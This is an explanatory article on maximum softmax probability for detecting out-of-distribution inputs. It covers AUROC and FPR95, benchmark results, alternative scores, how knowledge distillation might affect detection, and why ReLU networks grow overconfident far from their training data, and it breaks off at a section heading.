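# Maximum softmax probability as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and what knowledge distillation does to it

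## What is maximum softmax probability, and what is distillation?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability that a neural-network classifier assigns to any class. Engineers use it to score how familiar an input is, since a low value suggests that the input is unlike the network's training data. Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger network, the teacher. It is a standard way to fit a classifier onto a phone or another small device, where the classifier will receive unfamiliar inputs. Studies conflict on whether distillation makes MSP worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

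A classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every input. Its designers assume that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. This assumption is often wrong. A network trained to classify only animals, for example, will label a photograph of a car as some animal. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a harder case. The standard list of 1,000 classes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes the Monarch butterfly but not the Viceroy, a different species with nearly the same wings. All 525 classifiers in the study labelled more than half of the Viceroy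 photographs as Monarchs.

A wrong label does the most damage when the model assigns it high confidence, because nothing prompts a person to check it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established MSP as the standard baseline, gives the example of a medical model that makes a confident diagnosis when it should call in a doctor. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent examples from driving, such as small animals and debris on the road. It also notes that in October 2026 Tesla's chief executive named detecting pets at night as the main obstacle to extending the company's robotaxi service in Austin. A system that can detect unfamiliar inputs can slow down or ask a human.

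### From logits to a threshold

For each class k on its list the network computes a raw score zₖ, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are positive and add up to 1. The MSP of an input x is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as cat, dog or horse, and one photograph produces the logits (5, 2, 1). Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the MSP is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94. A second photograph produces the logits (2, 1.5, 1). The exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, the total is 14.6, and the MSP is 0.51. The classifier predicts "cat" both times, but with much less confidence the second time. With three classes, the MSP cannot fall below one third, the value it takes when all the logits are equal.

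To turn the score into a decision, an engineer picks a threshold λ. The system accepts the input as familiar if MSP(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. With λ = 0.7, it would accept the first photograph and flag the second. Engineers usually choose λ by scoring a set of familiar inputs and setting the threshold so that a high share of them, typically 95%, passes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) also does this. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is convenient because nobody can list in advance everything a classifier might meet. But it lets the engineer control only the rate of false alarms, so the number of unfamiliar inputs the system wrongly accepts depends on the network.

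### Near and far

Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and inputs from another source out-of-distribution (OOD). In work on classifiers, OOD nearly always refers to inputs from classes the network was not trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a network trained to recognize dogs, because dog is still one of the network's classes.

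Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others, and benchmarks divide them into near and far. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far OOD data also come from a visibly different domain. CIFAR-10, for example, is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other sets of small object photographs, as near OOD data. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

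The line between near and far OOD data is harder to draw for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how poorly detectors did on them, so detectors do worse on near OOD data there partly by definition. The distinction also applies to data other than images. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, studied networks that identify web services from encrypted internet traffic. In that study, a near unknown is a single service the classifier wasn't trained on, from a category it was trained on. A far unknown belongs to a category, such as search or social media, that is entirely absent from the training data.

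### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures dominate the literature, and a toy example is enough to show how both work. Suppose a network gives ten inputs the following MSPs:

- Familiar: 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.62
- Unfamiliar: 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.51, 0.40

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar inputs make 25 pairs. The familiar inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, those at 0.94 and 0.88 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

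FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. With five familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.62. Two of the five unfamiliar inputs score above it, at 0.95 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident familiar inputs. If the familiar input at 0.62 had scored 0.45 instead, AUROC would drop only from 0.84 to 0.76, but FPR95 would double to 80%. Papers define FPR95 in two opposite ways. Abbasi, like Sun and colleagues, treats familiar inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the system wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the original ten scores, this is 60% rather than 40%. AUROC is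 the same under both conventions.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are in deployment. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs, even a detector that catches every unfamiliar input will raise about fifty false alarms for each correct one.

### Ranking and calibration

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Ranking requires only that familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones. A network can therefore overstate every probability and still separate the two groups perfectly, or have accurate probabilities on average and fail to separate them at all.

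Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two imaginary stock-market models to show the difference between calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Although it is poorly calibrated, an investor who acted only on the 0.6 answers would never lose. Hendrycks and Gimpel found something similar when they gave random noise to a real digit classifier. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, far too high as a probability, yet MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC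 of 0.90.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one constant. Findings differ on whether this also improves the ranking of answers by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that rescaling of this kind improves calibration but rarely changes the order of the scores. Galil and colleagues, who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that it mostly improved the order too. Both results concern right and wrong answers rather than familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

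Temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) if there are three or more classes, but not if there are only two. For example, the logits (10, 9, 0) give an MSP of 0.73 and the logits (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.75. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 reverses the order, with MSPs of 0.54 and 0.44. How often this happens depends on the network and the data.

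### Rival scores

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (9, 6, 5) and (5, 2, 1) both give an MSP of 0.94, although each logit in the first set is higher by 4. Two of the main alternatives to MSP keep the information about the logits' overall level that softmax discards.

The first is the maximum logit, the largest zₖ. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them similar. When a familiar image's exact class is hard to determine, softmax spreads probability over several similar classes, so the image can have a low MSP.

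The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy with a minus sign in front and then use negative energy as the score, so that higher again means more familiar. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar house number whose MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, nearly a tie, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The three scores obey a simple identity:

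log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

For the logits (5, 2, 1), the maximum logit is 5 and the energy score is 5.07. The difference is −0.07, and its exponential is the maximum softmax probability, 0.94, up to rounding.

Feature-space detectors measure how far a new input's features, rather than its outputs, lie from those of the training data. An input's features are the list of numbers that represents it in the network's last hidden layer. Sun and colleagues use the distance to the k-th nearest training example. An older method uses the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each class, which assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud.

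### How distillation works

Ordinary training tells a classifier only the correct class of each example. A trained teacher supplies more, because it also gives some probability to the wrong classes. Balachandran and Prashant (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, take the case of a leopard, which looks somewhat like a tiger and nothing like a bicycle. The teacher's whole distribution, used as a training label, is a soft target. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before softmax, and a T above 1 flattens the probabilities so that the small ones carry more weight. In current notation the student minimises

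L = (1 − α) · CE(y, s(1)) + α · T² · KL(t(T) ‖ s(T))

where t(T) and s(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class y. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ / sₖ), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The weight α sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the soft targets, which differs from the divergence only by an amount the student cannot change.

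The logits from the two earlier photographs can serve as a teacher's and a student's logits for the same photograph of a cat. The teacher's are (5, 2, 1) and the student's are (2, 1.5, 1). Balachandran and Prashant used T = 4 and α = 0.5. The student gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 at temperature 1, so its cross-entropy is −log 0.51 = 0.68. At temperature 4, the teacher's probabilities are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 and the student's are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, a divergence of 0.059. Multiplying the divergence by T² = 16 gives 0.94. With each term weighted by 0.5, the loss is 0.34 + 0.47 = 0.81.

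Without the factor of 16, the teacher's term would contribute only 0.03. Hinton and colleagues explain that the gradients from the soft targets, which steer the student's training, shrink in proportion to 1/T², so without this scaling, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Abbasi used α = 0.9 with temperatures of 1 and 4, while Hinton and colleagues used temperatures as high as 20 in one experiment. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

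Adding the same constant to all of the student's logits changes neither term of the loss. Distillation therefore pushes the student to copy the differences between the teacher's logits, but does not directly push it to copy their overall level. MSP depends only on the differences, while the energy score and the maximum logit also depend on the overall level. Distillation only indirectly affects the hidden layer that feature-space detectors use.

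### Why small students, and what to compare them with

Large networks often can't run on the devices that receive the inputs. In their survey *Large Models for Small Devices*, Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) name memory, computation and energy as the limits. One system they cover diagnoses leaf diseases on a phone. Its developers distilled four networks into one small network and stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, which made it 671 times smaller and lowered accuracy from 99.15% to 97.46%. Abbasi's traffic classifiers have to run on network probes that can spare only a fraction of a processor core for each connection, and the student there has 101,000 parameters, compared with the teacher's 11.3 million. Chatbot moderation has similar limits. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small safety filters distilled from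 Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. Without a graphics processor, large filters of that kind can take several seconds to process a single request.

"Degrades after distillation" can mean that a score is worse for the student than for its teacher, or worse than for the same network trained without a teacher. Accuracy figures illustrate the difference. In Balachandran and Prashant's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the teacher reached 78.54% accuracy. A small network called MobileNetV2 reached 73.25% when trained on the ordinary labels alone, and 75.47% with the teacher's help. The distilled student was thus about 3 points worse than its teacher, but about 2 points better than the same network trained without one.

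Someone planning to replace a large network with a small one can compare the student with its teacher to see how much detection performance would be lost. This comparison can't show that distillation caused the loss, because the student is also much smaller. Testing that requires comparing the distilled student with a directly trained student, which is the same small network trained on ordinary labels without a teacher. A distilled student could detect unfamiliar inputs less well than its teacher but better than the directly trained student.

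Even the directly trained student is an imperfect control. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors, a smaller network trained without the teacher made 146, and the same smaller network trained with soft targets made 74. But the network trained without the teacher had no regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Soft targets are themselves a regulariser, so some of the improvement might have come from any regulariser. Abbasi makes this objection to earlier work on distillation, and therefore also tests students trained with label smoothing, which involves no teacher and moves a little probability from the correct class evenly to all the classes.

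## How well does the softmax baseline detect unfamiliar inputs?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) does better than guessing on every task in its original tests, and does worst on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the known classes, called near-OOD inputs. On the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a familiar photograph has a higher MSP than a near-OOD one about 76% of the time. Newer detectors beat MSP by a wide margin on some networks, but many of them do worse than MSP on others.

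### The original tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. MSP separated their CIFAR-10 classifier's test photographs from pictures of scenery with an AUROC of 0.95, and the AUROC was 0.91 for their CIFAR-100 classifier. For a classifier of handwritten digits, MSP separated the digits from other handwritten characters with an AUROC of 0.96, but from printed characters with only 0.85.

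The text results varied more. MSP reached 0.95 against reviews of other products for a network trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable. It reached 0.75 for a network trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested against five topics excluded from its training. The weakest result came from a network trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. For this network, MSP reached 0.80 on words from tweets and only 0.61 on words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles.

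The speech experiments help to show that MSP can detect a change in the input only if the change makes the network less confident in its answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed clear speech with background noise from airports, restaurants, trains and other places, then measured how well MSP separated the noisy clips from the clean ones. One network made more than twice as many transcription errors in the noise, and its AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. The noise barely affected the accuracy of a second network, which classified short slices of sound. Its error rate was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech, and its AUROC averaged 0.80, falling to 0.68 for restaurant noise.

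For the second network, Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that did much better, averaging 0.97. It adds layers that reconstruct the input and learn to distinguish clean examples from artificially noised ones. These layers need extra training, whereas any classifier already produces an MSP.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that "the prediction probability viewed in isolation can be misleading". Their digit classifier averaged 92% confidence on printed characters and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. MSP still detected the printed characters, as it did random noise, but a seemingly strict threshold, such as 0.9, may let most unfamiliar inputs through.

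### MSP on the current benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared MSP with dozens of later methods in OpenOOD v1.5. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged three training runs for each. For the full ImageNet, they used a larger, pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC for near and far OOD inputs, in that order.

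| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 0.881 / 0.910 | 0.837 / 0.908 | 0.771 / 0.876 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 / 0.911 | 0.829 / 0.911 | 0.765 / 0.896 |
| Energy score | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
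| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.819 / 0.923 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

ReAct and ASH alter the activations in the network's last hidden layer before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, while ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest.

The newer methods gain most on far OOD inputs. On the full ImageNet, ASH beats MSP by 0.105 on far OOD inputs but by only 0.022 on near ones. On near OOD inputs for the 200-class subset, of the 20 detectors that Zhang and colleagues applied to an ordinarily trained network, only the temperature-scaled version of MSP did better than MSP. No method was best everywhere. ASH leads on ImageNet but is far behind MSP on CIFAR-10, and the nearest-neighbour method has the opposite pattern.

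On CIFAR-100, MSP's detection score was 0.803 on near OOD inputs and 0.778 on far ones, so the far inputs were slightly harder to detect. A digit or texture that looks nothing like the training photographs can still get a high MSP.

These figures all come from tests where the familiar photographs closely resemble the training data. OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also has two "full-spectrum" leaderboards. These also treat corrupted or restyled pictures of known classes as familiar, so a good detector should accept them. Zhang and colleagues found the full-spectrum version difficult for every current approach.

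### Mistakes in the test sets

Benchmarks count some correct detector decisions as errors because their OOD test sets include images of objects from the classifier's own classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports the share of such images in random samples of 400 from each of the main OOD test sets for ImageNet. It was 59.5% in a set of places, 57.0% in a set of species, 41.6% in SSB-hard, 38.2% in the set used to compare 525 ImageNet classifiers, and 25.6% in a set of textures.

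Such images lower the scores of good networks. One photograph labelled as a flying fox, a kind of bat, also shows oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network identified the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark would count as a failure to detect an unfamiliar input. A weaker network called the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which would count as a successful detection.

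SSB-hard is one of the two datasets in OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet. By a rough calculation, even a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 0.79 on it, because 41.6% of its images are familiar ones mislabelled as unfamiliar. The detector would rank every truly unfamiliar image below every familiar test image, but it would rank the mislabelled images below familiar test images only half the time, which gives 0.584 + 0.416 / 2 = 0.79. Part of the gap between MSP's 0.760 and a perfect score therefore comes from the mislabelled images.

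Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, by checking each image by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and none of the images shows an ImageNet object. They tested a range of detectors on more than two dozen networks and were surprised to find that many did not consistently improve on MSP. The energy score, for example, had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on eight of the nine networks pretrained only on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, but on only one of the twelve networks trained on the 1,000 classes alone.

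Two kinds of feature-space detector did beat MSP fairly consistently. One was the relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. The other used the angle between an input's features and those typical of each class. With a ResNet-50, MSP wrongly accepted 72.4% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, compared with 69.5% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 62.1% for the better of two angle-based scores. The best combination, a pretrained vision transformer with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, accepted 27.5%, while MSP on the same network accepted 51.9%.

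Even that combination failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels.

MSP did better on very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested synthetic inputs such as plain black, white and grey rectangles, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With one ImageNet-trained network, MSP rejected all of these and the Mahalanobis distance accepted them all. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which did very well on NINCO, failed several of the synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. An engineer who replaces MSP with a stronger detector may therefore lose protection against a camera fault.

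### One network trained 56 ways

The NINCO results suggest that a detector's success depends on the network it is used with, but those networks differ in design, size and training data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight test sets included near and far OOD photographs, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and the synthetic images from NINCO.

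None of the 56 networks had been optimised for OOD detection. Some were trained on altered photographs, and some were first trained without labels. Others had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist small input changes designed to mislead it. Another group was trained with recent recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. MSP was among the lower-ranked methods. SCALE, which rescales activations much as ASH does, had the best average rank, but that was only 5.15, so it was often not the best choice. GRAM, which examines how features vary together in several layers of the network, also did well. It had done badly in OpenOOD, with an AUROC of 0.617 on near OOD inputs for the full ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, closer to the one its inventors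 published, and a wider choice of test sets, so such rankings can also depend on the code.

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of unfamiliar input accounted for 34%, the choice of network alone for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. The interaction between network and detector, meaning how much one detector's advantage over another changes from network to network, accounted for 21%. That share rose to about a third when they left out the near OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle.

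Whether ReAct beats the maximum logit depends on how the network was trained. On the original ResNet-50, ReAct was better, with an FPR95 of 17% against 31% for the maximum logit. On a version trained with TorchVision 2, a recent high-accuracy recipe, ReAct was worse, with 89% against 78%. ReAct relies on a pattern of activations that appears with the original training but not with the new recipe.

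Distillation also changes how a network learns, so a detector that works well on ordinary networks may work badly on a distilled one. A student could look better or worse than its teacher depending on which score is used.

### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs

A low MSP can mean that the input belongs to no known class, or that it belongs to a known class that the network can't reliably distinguish from the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for detecting both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

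Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the two uses overlap. They divided the familiar photographs into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then compared each group with the unfamiliar images.

| Score | Correct vs. unfamiliar | Misclassified vs. unfamiliar | Correct vs. misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
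| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

MSP has the best score of the three in the first column and by far the worst in the second. An unfamiliar image has a higher MSP than a misclassified familiar photograph in about one comparison out of three. GRAM distinguishes correctly classified photographs from misclassified ones no better than chance. Much of what MSP detects is therefore the likelihood of an error, which is high for both unfamiliar inputs and difficult familiar ones.

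This probably raised the original AUROC figures. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their familiar images as the whole test set in one passage and as only the correctly classified part in another. The proportions of familiar and unfamiliar images in their tables fit the second description better. If so, their comparisons left out the familiar images that are hardest to separate from unfamiliar ones using MSP.

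How much the overlap matters depends on what the system does with a flagged input. If the aim is to send probable mistakes to a person, a score that catches both unfamiliar inputs and misclassified familiar ones is useful, because a classifier's label for an input from an unknown class is always wrong. Many of the false alarms will also be worth checking. If the aim is to discover new classes, MSP will also flag many difficult photographs of known classes.

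Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion with different networks. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, an older image network, and on a vision transformer pretrained on other data. The training sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. MSP and similar probability-based scores were the best at catching misclassified images on both networks.

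Scores other than MSP did best at detecting unfamiliar images. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit led for near OOD inputs, and scores based on distances and class boundaries became stronger as the inputs grew less similar to the training data. On the vision transformer, most of the leading scores measure how badly an input's features fit the main patterns in the training features. MSP was not among the scores that led most often, even though Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones, the comparison that suits MSP best.

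They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network using only how its features are arranged, such as how tightly each class clusters. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks produced good shortlists of detectors for ResNet-18 networks, but its shortlists for ImageNet models and vision transformers were about as good as random ones of the same size. An engineer with a new type of network still has to test the detectors on it.

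### Does a more accurate network detect better?

The overlap with errors gives one reason to expect that accuracy helps. Every comparison behind the AUROC involves a familiar image that the network classified either correctly or incorrectly, so if a is the network's accuracy,

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

With Krumpl and colleagues' averages for MSP, a network with 76% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.76 × 0.907 + 0.24 × 0.677 = 0.85. With the same averages, a network with 86% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC would rise because the network misclassified fewer familiar images, even if it were no better at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

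More accurate networks tend to detect unfamiliar inputs better. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP's average FPR95 on NINCO fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose, and accuracy and detection were also positively linked in the comparison of 525 ImageNet classifiers. But the more accurate networks in such comparisons are often larger, newer in design or pretrained on more data, and any of these differences could explain the better detection.

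Krumpl and colleagues held the model design and training data fixed and found that detection first improved with accuracy and then worsened. For models up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.38, and AUROC rose especially steeply for MSP. For more accurate models, the correlation averaged −0.08 across all detectors.

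Most of the networks in the rising half of this pattern had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so the rise may reflect the strength of that training more than accuracy itself. The correlation in the falling half is very weak, although some individual networks did badly. TorchVision 2 produced the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but an average AUROC of only 0.74. Two other recipes produced almost identical accuracies, 80.14% and 80.15%, but average AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.76.

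Some ways of raising accuracy also help detection. A network trained with AugMix, which mixes differently altered copies of each photograph, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.90, among the best of the 56. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised MSP's AUROC on near OOD inputs from 0.760 to 0.775 for the full ImageNet.

MixUp and CutMix had the opposite effect. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Both raised accuracy, but they reduced the range of the network's features and brought the largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the maximum logit's FPR95 rose from 31% for the original network to 58% with MixUp and 71% with CutMix. TorchVision 2, the source of the 78% mentioned earlier,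 uses both methods together with label smoothing.

Calibration did not predict detection performance any better. The correlation between the two was weak overall and came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

A distilled student and a directly trained one share the same design, so they differ in much the same way as these 56 networks do. In Balachandran and Prashant's CIFAR-100 experiment, distillation raised a small network's accuracy by about 2 points. If MSP's AUROC stayed at 0.907 against correctly classified images and 0.677 against misclassified ones, this gain would raise its overall AUROC by only about 0.005. Any larger change, up or down, would have to come from the soft targets' effect on the student's confidence.

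## Why can a network be confident about something it has never seen?

A classifier is ordinarily trained only on examples of its known classes. It learns to tell these classes apart, but nothing in that training requires low confidence on other inputs. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) if it resembles a known class in the features the network uses, or even if it resembles nothing in the training data. It is harder to explain why MSP detects unfamiliar inputs as often as it does.

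### The level that softmax discards

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. The logits (105, 102, 101) therefore give the same MSP as (5, 2, 1), although their energy score is higher by 100. If high logits for all classes mean that the network has detected a lot of evidence in an image, MSP doesn't reflect that.

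Liu and colleagues argue that MSP is a biased score. Its logarithm is the maximum logit minus the energy score, and both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their test of a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing MSP with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on house numbers and textures, so the energy score's advantage in this test was largely confined to strict thresholds.

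The cross-entropy loss, like MSP, doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, so it isn't obvious that the level of the logits should carry any information. Liu and colleagues argue that training on an example nevertheless tends to raise its energy score. Take the logits (2, 1.5, 1), where the first class is correct. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the first by 0.49 and lowers the other two by 0.31 and 0.19. The logits become (2.49, 1.19, 0.81), and the energy score rises from 2.68 to 2.87. But the average logit is still 1.5, so the energy score has risen only because the logits have spread apart, which also raises MSP. Training only loosely constrains the overall level, which may help explain why the energy score works better than MSP on some networks and worse on others.

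### Far from the training data

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident along almost every direction away from the origin.

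The proof uses the fact that each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The units thus divide the input space into a finite number of convex, flat-sided regions, with one set of linear functions in each. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line, which can't leave a convex region and come back to it later. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the top logit and all the others grows without limit, and the MSP approaches 1.

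Suppose that a network has two classes, and that in the last region its logits are 0.5α + 1 and 0.3α + 2.

| α | First logit | Second logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 0.9999 |

The network doesn't strongly favor any class at α = 5 but gives one class nearly all the probability at α = 50, although the input has only moved further from the training data. Dividing the logits by a temperature would make this happen at a larger α but not prevent it. The energy score wouldn't help either, since it rises from 4.2 to 26.0 over the same range.

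Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on images of random noise, multiplying each by larger and larger factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

Most of the enlarged inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range. This is an important limit on the theorem, which requires inputs that can grow without bound. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise back to valid pixel values, each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

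The problem comes from the type of network, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from the distances to stored training examples, give almost equal confidence to every class when an input is far from the data. For ReLU networks, they proposed a training method that adds noise images, alters them to make the network as confident as possible, and trains the network to be unsure about the altered images. On CIFAR-10, this raised MSP's AUROC against house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981 without increasing the error rate. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like those of CIFAR-10, AUROC fell slightly from 0.856 to 0.852.

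Even after this training, enlarging the noise enough usually produced high confidence again. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a method that guarantees low confidence far from the data. The method trains the classifier together with models that estimate how common an input is among familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Many similar classes

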